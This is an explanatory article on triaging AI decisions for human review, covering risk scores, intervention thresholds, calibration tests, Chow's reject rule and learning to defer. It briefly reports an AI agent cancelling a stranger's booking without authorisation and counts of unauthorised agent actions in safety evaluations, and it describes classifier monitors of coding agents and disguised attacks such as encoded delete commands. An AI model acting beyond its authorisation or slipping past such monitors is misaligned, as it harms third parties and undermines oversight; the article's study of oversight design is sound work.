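# Triaging AI decisions for human review: risk thresholds, tiers of checks and reviewer attention

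## What it means to triage AI decisions for human review

Triaging an AI system's decisions means sorting them by risk so that some take effect automatically and others go to a person. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency. Organisations use triage when a system makes more decisions than their staff can check, as is common in medical imaging, visa processing and the supervision of AI agents that write code.

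Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a software tool to triage applications for visitor records, the documents that let visitors stay in Canada longer. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves the applicant's eligibility in routine cases, meaning those an officer would very probably approve, and sends complex cases to an officer for a full manual review. The tool cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer then runs the security and criminal checks on every application and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, similar models have sorted visa applications from China and India since 2018, and temporary resident visa applications from all other countries since January 2022.

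The tool's decision is that an applicant is eligible, and the decision is wrong when the applicant is not. A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong, how bad the error would be, or both. IRCC publishes no such number. It keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud and discloses only that they have an if-then form. It derives some of them by using past files to find how likely an officer would be to approve a similar case. One minus that probability is a risk score for how likely the decision is to be wrong. The *intervention threshold* is the score at or above which a decision goes to human review. For a visitor record, it separates routine cases from complex ones.

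*Escalation* means passing a decision to the next level of checking, and the *escalation rate* is the share of all decisions that go to human review. This rate varies widely in practice. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of studies in which software cleared X-rays without a radiologist, found that the software handled 42.3% of images on average, which leaves an escalation rate of about 58%. The share handled automatically ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across publications, largely because some studies drew on the general population and others on groups in which disease was more likely.

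A *tier* is one level of checking, with its own checker, its own cost and its own power to allow, block or escalate. IRCC's tool can allow or escalate but cannot block. Escalating too many applications takes up officers' time and delays answers to applicants. If the tool allows an application from an ineligible person, that person gets through unless the officer at the final stage notices.

Two more terms describe how well a tier works. Its *catch rate* is the share of the wrong decisions reaching it that it stops. For IRCC's tool, stopping a decision means sending it to an officer. A *false alarm* is an acceptable decision that a check flags or blocks. IRCC expects officers to approve the majority of the applications that the tool escalates, so by this definition most of its escalations are false alarms. This doesn't by itself show that the tool works badly, because even a good score will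 flag mostly right decisions when wrong ones are rare.

Medicine makes the trade-off between the two quantities easier to see, because doctors measure both (they call the catch rate for disease *sensitivity*). DERM is a tool that analyses photographs of suspicious skin lesions. According to England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), when DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway, either automatically or after a health professional has given a second read. NICE noted that some clinicians worried DERM would label too many low-risk lesions as high-risk and so cause unnecessary biopsies. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment, and found that the AI had high sensitivity for cancer but that its diagnosis matched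 the final laboratory diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases. One possible reason is deliberate caution. Software may give a mole a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being a melanoma and still label it a melanoma, because missing a melanoma is so much worse than a needless clinic visit. Hospital trusts can have that balance altered to suit their own attitude to risk. Researchers are still studying whether DERM gets the balance right. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes NICE's recommendation as conditional for three years while they gather evidence on DERM's clinical value and cost.

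People also use "triage" in a weaker sense. In radiology it often means reordering the queue so that radiologists see abnormal images sooner, as in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses it for sorting study-permit files into bins for officers with the right expertise. In both uses a person still looks at every case, so a bad score causes delay or a poor match. When some decisions take effect without human review, a bad score lets errors through unseen.

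### Three forms of human involvement

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect (often called *human in the loop*), watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong (often called *human on the loop*), or review decisions afterwards, usually a sample of them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a related distinction between control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which works at the policy level or after the event and mostly detects and repairs failures.

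Prior approval can become a formality, though it looks the safest of the three because nothing happens without consent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to a great deal of clicking and then to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Manheim and Homewood also worry that an organisation can put a person in the loop merely to tick a box, in a system that wasn't built to respect the person's judgment, so that the process stays automatic and only appears to have oversight.

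Monitoring means people don't have to approve each decision, but they must be able to understand what is happening and react in time. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time because it happens too fast. Manheim and Homewood think the same is true of code that a language model writes inside a complex system, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Later review allows more time, but it comes too late to prevent harm in the cases it examines, and it works only if the reviewer can recognise an error. Manheim and Homewood argue that more review helps where the first reviewer was careless, but not where the reviewers lack the understanding to see that kind of failure at all.

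Triage mixes the three. Decisions above the threshold get prior approval, and the organisation can monitor or sample the ones below it. IRCC, for example, routinely checks that its tools' results are consistent with applications that received a full human review. The closest category in Manheim and Homewood's scheme is anomaly detection, in which nobody watches continuously but an alert calls in someone who can intervene. They insist that this kind of preventive oversight requires control, so a flagged decision has to wait for the reviewer. If a payment leaves the bank before the reviewer acts on the alert, the reviewer is doing later review.

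### A moving threshold and a hierarchy of checks

The simplest arrangement has one fixed threshold and one group of reviewers. Two refinements of it are called *dynamic* thresholds and *hierarchical* triage.

A dynamic threshold changes with workload, the condition of the reviewers or observed errors. One reason to change it is that the burden of asking a person varies. Earlier models of delegation tended to treat this burden as constant, which, as *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) points out, implies either an endless supply of human effort or workers paid by the task. The paper instead models reviewers as a queue, in which each escalated case lengthens the wait for the others, so there is reason to escalate less when the queue is long. A threshold can also change as the system learns. *Careful Judge* (2026) describes a system named CARE that queries a person when it is uncertain and uses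 the answer to handle similar cases alone later. On four datasets, from language, vision, driving and robotics, its decisions stayed in line with human ones while it sent people substantially fewer questions. The paper acknowledges that where human review is sparse and selective, the pattern of disagreement between people and machine may be difficult to learn.

Hierarchy means that machines handle the low-risk cases and people see the high-risk ones first. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) gives AI systems autonomy over simple, low-risk tasks and increases human involvement as the risk rises, until people lead complicated, high-stakes work and the AI serves as critic. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't always hold. The paper cites research by Dai and Singh on healthcare, in which AI did best as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a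 second opinion for high-risk ones. For patients in the middle, where uncertainty was greatest, it was sometimes better not to use AI.

A hierarchy can include automated checkers above the system that acts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans, replacing prior approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, examines the agent's actions, lets the safe ones run and blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If it still makes no progress and the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. This fallback adds a crude dynamic threshold to the hierarchy.

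No single person invented this combination, and its parts date from different decades. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let a character-reading machine reject a character instead of guessing. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for rejecting and how a system's error rate relates to its rejection rate in general. This work led to machine learning with a reject option, which pairs a predictor with a "rejector" that withholds predictions likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the field in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), Bartlett and Wegkamp assigned an explicit penalty to each rejection, and around the same time El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised selective classification,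 in which a classifier answers only some cases. Learning to defer then added the person who receives the withheld cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 presented deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of human and machine, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 treated the prediction and the choice to defer as a single problem.

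### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 100 of them are wrong. Every wrong decision costs the same $1,000, so the risk score only has to estimate how likely a decision is to be wrong. A review costs $5. The 1,000 decisions with the highest risk scores include 80 of the 100 errors, and reviewers catch every error they see.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors among them | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net gain |
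|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1,000 | 80 | $5,000 | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| Other 9,000 | 20 | $45,000 | $20,000 | −$25,000 |
| All 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Reviewing every decision is better than reviewing none, but reviewing only the riskiest tenth is worth 50% more than reviewing them all. Finding an error costs $62.50 in that group and $2,250 in the rest, which is more than twice the $1,000 cost of the error itself. A $5 review pays for itself only where the chance of error exceeds 0.5%, and the other 9,000 decisions average about 0.2%. The escalation rate is 10%, and the score's catch rate is 80%. Of the 1,000 decisions that reach a reviewer, 920 are false alarms. The service also accepts a loss of $20,000 a day from the 20 errors below the threshold, which it can't identify without reviewing the other 9,000 decisions.

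This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the score identifies errors better than chance. If it didn't, the 1,000 decisions would contain about 10 errors instead of 80, and the same $5,000 would prevent a loss of $10,000. A score can also miss one source of error. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A score that detects only ambiguity could rank a novel case among the safest of the day.

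The other assumption is that the reviewer catches the errors. Reviewers who caught half would save $40,000 instead of $80,000, with no change in the escalation rate. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for qualifying AI agents before companies deploy them, therefore rejects the deferral rate as a test of whether a deployment is acceptable, because the rate doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. Human review can also add errors. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security analysts who review alerts and are right about 90% of real attacks. When the analysts have time for every alert instead of about an eighth of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss some real attacks.

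## Scoring the risk of a single decision

The running example treated all errors as equally harmful. In practice some do more harm than others, and a score based only on the likelihood of error can then send the wrong cases to reviewers. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes to delete a database that has no backup, because it is 99% confident that the database is an unused copy. The agent has also drafted a reply to a customer. It is 70% confident that the reply is right, and an employee will read the draft before sending it. If the company reviews everything below 90% confidence, a reviewer checks the draft and the agent deletes the database without review.

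The *expected loss*, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its severity, ranks the two cases in the opposite order. Suppose the company loses $1,000,000 if the database turns out to be the live one. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $10,000. If the draft is wrong, the employee spends $2 worth of time fixing it, and a 30% chance of that is an expected loss of 60 cents. If a review costs $5, the company should review the deletion but not the draft.

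### What makes an error severe

These two cases differ largely in reversibility, since an employee can correct a draft but nobody can restore a database that has no backup. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reserves human review for agent actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB says banks should consider customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty when deciding which agent actions need approval. He would have a person review a large transfer to a new counterparty, but perhaps not an agent's work assembling documents within tight permissions. He concedes that the industry still needs evidence on where such checks catch real problems.

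Severity grows with the number of people affected, including any outside the conversation. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation.

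An agent in that position could be almost certain that its command would work, and the money at stake is trivial. The problem was that nobody had authorised it to cancel a stranger's booking. A small expected loss doesn't give an agent permission, so authorisation works better as a separate yes-or-no check than as part of a score that multiplies probability by severity. SC Media also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 safety-evaluation runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

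An estimated probability of 1% deserves more trust for a type of decision the system has made thousands of times than for one that is new to it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contributor's post on Futurium, a site hosted by the European Commission, proposes giving each score a range. A reviewer learns more from a risk of 0.4 that probably lies between 0.35 and 0.45 than from a 0.4 with a very wide range.

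Expected loss also does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare, very large ones. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both come to $100. A service that makes 10,000 decisions of the first kind every day loses about $1 million a day and can budget for it. If it makes 10,000 of the second kind, it loses nothing on most days but loses $100 million about once every 100 days. The average daily loss is the same, but a single $100 million loss may put the service out of business.

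The small probability is also much harder to check. To be 95% sure that an error occurs no more than once in a million decisions, the service would need about three million decisions in a row without an error, or 300 days' worth. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $1,000 instead of $100, and about half of all weeks would still pass without an error. An organisation that could not survive the worst case therefore has reason to send such decisions to a person, however small the estimated probability is.

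### Where the probability comes from

The easiest risk signal to obtain is the system's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and a developer with access to those probabilities can use them to calculate a confidence in the answer. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work finding that, in models trained on human ratings of their answers, the stated confidence was more reliable than the underlying probabilities.

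The developer can also estimate confidence from agreement among samples. If the model is run ten times on the same question and eight runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. This multiplies the computation needed, and a model that has learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time and so receive a high score. The survey describes BSDetector, a method by Chen and Mueller that combines agreement with the model's assessment of its own answer. In their tests, it identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT more accurately than the alternatives, though both models are now old.

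A separate model can score a decision's risk so that the system doesn't have to judge itself. For example, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a program that guards a coding agent by applying fixed rules to clear cases and using a language model to score the risk of the rest from 0 to 100. The score combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so nobody can test it as a probability without first deciding what it estimates.

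The wording of the question matters too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for estimates of an agent's success before, during and after its work. Asking the assessor to look for bugs produced the best calibration. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. One possible explanation is that finished work looks persuasive whether or not it is right.

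### Testing calibration

A score is calibrated when about 5% of the decisions scored 5% likely to be wrong turn out to be wrong, and likewise for other scores. To test this, people group past decisions into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its decisions that were wrong.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its estimate for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers set aside 13 conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and used a computer to check the successful proofs step by step.

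| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

The model was overconfident in every band. Its *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated and actual rates weighted by the number of cases in each band, was 51 percentage points. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bands, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

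Yet the stated chances still put the problems in a useful order. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time (a figure known as the AUROC), compared with 50% for guessing. That order is enough for an organisation that reviews a fixed number of decisions a day, but one that compares expected loss with the cost of a review needs the probabilities themselves, and here they would be badly misleading. If it had accepted every attempt with a stated chance of failure of 30% or less, 20 of the 26 accepted attempts would have been failures.

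The study probably overstates the problem for ordinary work. The model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours the ones it overrated. Research mathematics is also far from routine work, and there were only nine successes.

Replacing each band's stated probability with its past success rate can repair a badly calibrated score. If cases scored at 72% succeeded in three of 17 attempts, for example, their score becomes 18%. The survey calls this histogram binning. It corrects the probabilities but adds no information about which cases will fail. It also needs plenty of data, because with only 17 attempts, the band's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 41%.

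Calibration alone isn't enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. In the running example, that would mean scoring each of the 10,000 decisions as 1% likely to be wrong. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help reviewers choose which decisions to check.

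The broadest of these tests on easier questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 recent models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions were chosen to cause overconfidence, for example by asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known novel. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, despite answering only 70.5% correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

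Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind models of the previous generation. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. It is best to test each model on the specific task, since neither its accuracy nor its age is enough to predict how well it will do.

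Agents face a harder version of the problem because they must predict the outcome of many steps. Kaddour and colleagues found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Training can improve these predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent when the confidence it stated at each step matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. In one simulated environment, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. Training on recorded runs from three environments raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The agent used a fairly small model and worked in text-based simulations, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to work in a company.

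### Confident errors

The two kinds of miscalibration have very different consequences. If a score makes a sound decision look doubtful, the organisation wastes $5 on a review, but if it makes a wrong decision look safe, the error goes unreviewed, as 20 do each day in the running example.

These errors also tend to escape later correction, because reviewers give verdicts only on the cases that reach them. A team that recalibrates its score on those verdicts learns nothing about the decisions it let through. Its records will show no errors among those decisions, and unless it deliberately checks some low-scoring ones, it can mistake the lack of recorded errors for evidence that the decisions were correct.

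Khaitan and colleagues describe how such errors arise. The model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. The one problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It also gave two answers that were correct for the question as written, but only because the question left out a condition. In one, setting a parameter to zero made the equation impose no real requirement. A score that estimates whether the answer fits the question as written would rate both as safe, although neither solved the problem the mathematicians intended.

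Sometimes no threshold can separate the confident errors from the rest. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidences lay either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Moving the threshold from 40% to 70% would barely change which answers reached a person, and the wrong answers in the upper group would skip review either way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports poorer calibration on complex tasks and on tasks unlike the training data. Confidence is then least reliable where the organisation most needs it, which is a good reason to measure novelty separately and escalate unfamiliar cases even when the model's stated confidence is high.

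### Does "risky" have a correct answer?

All these tests work only if someone can eventually establish whether a decision was wrong. That is possible for a mathematical proof, but it's less clear when a coding agent installs a software package, because two competent engineers may disagree about whether it should have asked first, even if nothing bad happens.

Turan tried to measure this disagreement in June 2026 with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Most were hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised attacks, such as a delete command hidden in encoded text, and 12 harmless actions that looked alarming. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Three personas played by language models then stood in for reviewers and labelled the same actions. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

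Their agreement, by a measure called *Fleiss' kappa*, was 0.52. The measure corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree about 71% of the time. Most of the disagreement came from the pragmatic persona, which called 87 actions safe, against 45 for the cautious one. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (0.71 on the two-rater version of kappa), but the pragmatic persona scored only 0.42 and 0.47 with them. The majority view of the three personas matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

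Turan concludes that there is no single correct label. The exercise is weak evidence for that because the personas were designed to have different attitudes to risk, so some of their disagreement was built in. The choice of hard cases probably lowered agreement further. Human engineers might agree with each other more often or less often than the personas did, and finding out would require running the exercise with people.

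Still, the pattern suggests separating two questions: how likely an action is to destroy something, and how much risk a company will accept to spare its staff an interruption. The first has a factual answer, even if it's hard to estimate, while the second is a choice the company can make before any reviewer sees a case.

Turan assigns a penalty to each kind of error: 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe one. On the 125 actions scored, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, and avoiding every miss meant flagging nearly all the safe actions. Turan acknowledges that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would change the result, so the policy reflects the chosen penalties as well as the quality of the scorer. Turan limits the argument to fields such as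 agent actions and borderline content moderation, and excludes bank fraud, where the truth usually comes out and one can check who predicted it better.

### Regions where people trust the model

An organisation can also decide in advance in which cases a model's judgment will count. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this on the moderation of online comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They had some reason to try it, because moderators of a Reddit forum where they deployed a version of their model had asked them to switch it off for flagging too many harmless comments.

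In one experiment, 240 crowdworkers searched for comments containing a particular word and read them. Most of them also saw the model's labels, and if the model seemed reliable on comments with that word, they added the word to a list. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a listed word and the model predicted that it was toxic. Some of the best words were ordinary. For example, "you" worked well on Wikipedia comments because the model was good at distinguishing attacks from plain uses of the word.

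Success was measured by precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. People's rules raised precision above the model's own both on Wikipedia comments, the kind it was trained on, and on Reddit comments, which were not in its training data. On Wikipedia, combining the rules with the model also beat reporting every comment that contained a listed word, but it did not on Reddit, where the model was too weak for the rules to make up the difference. Showing people a list of the words the model relied on made the Reddit results slightly worse, possibly because it led them to pick common swear words that Reddit users often write without malice.

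The study predates ChatGPT, but the method doesn't depend on the type of model. It is useful for triage because it doesn't rely on the model's own confidence. If the organisation sends every case outside the trusted region to review, a person will see even the confident errors there. Lai and colleagues assumed instead that moderators would ignore those cases, as they do with existing keyword tools. However, people must spot the model's failures in advance, and their samples may not include the rare ones.

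### Decisions the law reserves for people

Some decisions require a person's involvement whatever their risk score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The test concerns the effect on the person, so a very low error rate doesn't exempt an automatic loan refusal. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

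The EU Court of Justice extended this to scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and a lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't assume that it satisfies Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, if that employee nearly always follows the score. A more cautious approach is to automate only approvals, as Canada's immigration department does.

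Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it.

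Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't generally require a person to review each decision, which leaves room for triage. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match from these systems until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

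The Futurium contributor reads more into the Act and argues that every consequential action by an agent needs its own recorded decision to permit, escalate or deny it. This is one person's interpretation, and the contributor acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical design. The Act's general wording leaves the standard uncertain, which supports Manheim and Homewood's complaint that policy texts often don't distinguish kinds of supervision clearly enough for anyone to evaluate a system against them.

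An amendment has also given companies longer to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 22 applies whether or not the human is the better decision-maker, and often the AI is better. Afroogh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced performance by about half a standard deviation. If accuracy were the only aim, the organisation should leave people out of such decisions.

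The argument for keeping them is that a person who loses a benefit or a job is owed more than a correct result. They should be able to explain their circumstances to someone who can understand them, ask for reasons, and hold someone responsible for the answer. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar point when they observe that patients often value human contact even where an AI would diagnose as well or better. But they treat it as a preference, which an organisation may weigh against cost. A right is stronger because the organisation can't withdraw it when reviewers are busy.

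The obvious objection is that less accurate decisions also wrong people. If people judging benefit claims make more mistakes than the software, some claimants lose money so that all of them can have a human decision, and they might well prefer the software. One answer is to let the software decide first, then give anyone who objects a fresh decision by a person who can change the software's decision. This keeps most of the accuracy and saves human attention for the people who want it, but it helps only those who know they can object and have time to do so.

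## Setting the threshold between automatic handling and human review

In the running example, a $5 review paid for itself when the chance of a $1,000 error was above 0.5%. That figure assumes that reviewers catch every error and never overturn a correct decision. Without those assumptions, the threshold depends on these quantities:

- p, the probability that the decision is wrong
- c, the cost of an error that takes effect
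- k, the cost of a review
- d, the reviewers' catch rate
- f, the rate at which reviewers overturn correct decisions
- g, the cost of overturning a correct decision

If the decision takes effect automatically, the expected loss is p·c. If it goes to a reviewer, the organisation pays k whatever happens. The reviewer may also miss an error, which adds p·(1 − d)·c to the expected loss, or overturn a correct decision, which adds (1 − p)·f·g. Review therefore pays when

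p·c > k + p·(1 − d)·c + (1 − p)·f·g

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·c from both sides leaves the loss that review prevents on the left and what it costs on the right:

p·c·d > k + (1 − p)·f·g

Solving for p gives the intervention threshold:

p > (k + f·g) / (c·d + f·g)

The table applies this to the running example, where c is $1,000 and k is $5. In the last column, reviewers also overturn 2% of correct decisions, and each of these errors costs $200, perhaps because a customer has to apply again.

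| Catch rate | Threshold if reviewers never overturn a correct decision | Threshold if they overturn 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 8.7% |

When reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, fewer decisions are worth sending to them. Sending them more cases to compensate for the errors they miss makes things worse. Suppose the riskiest 500 decisions of the day contain 65 errors and the next 500 contain 15. At a catch rate of 10%, reviewing the first group costs $2,500 and prevents $6,500 of losses. Reviewing the second group also costs $2,500 but prevents only $1,500 of losses, so the service saves $1,000 by not reviewing it. The service would gain far more by raising the catch rate from 10% to 50%, which would prevent five times the losses.

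An organisation needs to measure its catch rate before it can use the formula. If it assumes 100% when the actual rate is 10%, it sets the threshold at a tenth of the correct value.

The threshold also falls as the cost of an error rises. With perfect reviewers and a $5 review, it is 0.0005% for deleting the $1,000,000 database and 250% for the draft reply that costs $2 to fix. The chance of an error can't exceed 100%, so no such draft is worth reviewing.

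### Chow's rule

With perfect reviewers, the threshold for the probability of error is k/c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Chow published this rule in 1970 for machines that can reject a case instead of answering. It is usually written with the cost of an error set at 1 and the cost of rejection as a fraction of that. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which rejection costs 0.2, so the machine should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. In the running example, rejection costs 0.005, so the system should act alone only when that probability is above 99.5%.

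Hendrickx and colleagues point out that if rejection costs too much, answering every case costs less. With two possible answers, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so a machine should never reject a case if rejection costs more than half as much as an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies by case, which would suit an organisation whose reviews take five minutes for some files and an hour for others.

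Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If the machine must be 80% sure to decide alone, 88% and 96% lead to the same result. Poorly calibrated estimates for the safest decisions are therefore harmless as long as none of those decisions should have gone to review, but errors near the threshold matter. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, which they rarely are, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. A lender, for example, could use one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

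The rule also assigns each rejection a penalty that doesn't depend on who reviews the case or whether that person will decide it correctly.

### Learning to defer

A reviewer may be good at some cases and poor at others, so d and f vary from case to case. Let q be the probability that the final decision is wrong after a person has reviewed it. If wrongly overturning a decision costs as much as any other error, sending a case to a person pays when

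(p − q)·c > k

This is equivalent to the earlier inequality, since q equals p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·f. In the running example, a case should go to a reviewer if review would lower the chance of error by more than half a percentage point.

The decision the system is least certain about may then be the wrong one to send to a reviewer. Suppose one application rests on a scan so faint that the system has a 40% chance of error, and reviewers, who tend to guess at such scans, have a 45% chance. Another application includes a handwritten letter that the system can't read, so the system has a 10% chance of error, while a reviewer who reads the letter has a 2% chance. Reviewing the first application raises the expected loss from $400 to $450 and costs $5. Reviewing the second lowers the expected loss from $100 to $20, a gain of $75 after the cost of review. A threshold based only on the system's uncertainty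 would select the first application before the second.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu et al., 2019) compared ways of ranking cases for human review. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and full human effort. Training separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the human's errors brought larger gains. Ranking by the actual errors, which nobody would know in advance, did much better still, so the predictions had plenty of room to improve.

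In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with rejection learning, which ignores who receives the withheld cases. At each deferral rate, models that learned to defer were more accurate than those trained with rejection learning, because they adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who received their cases. They also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The best of them beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone.

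In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train the classifier and the rejector together, using only samples of the expert's past decisions. "Defer" can be pictured as an extra answer, so a system that sorts cases into ten categories has an eleventh option. Training penalizes an ordinary answer if it is wrong and a deferral if the expert is wrong. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty for consulting the expert, which corresponds to k.

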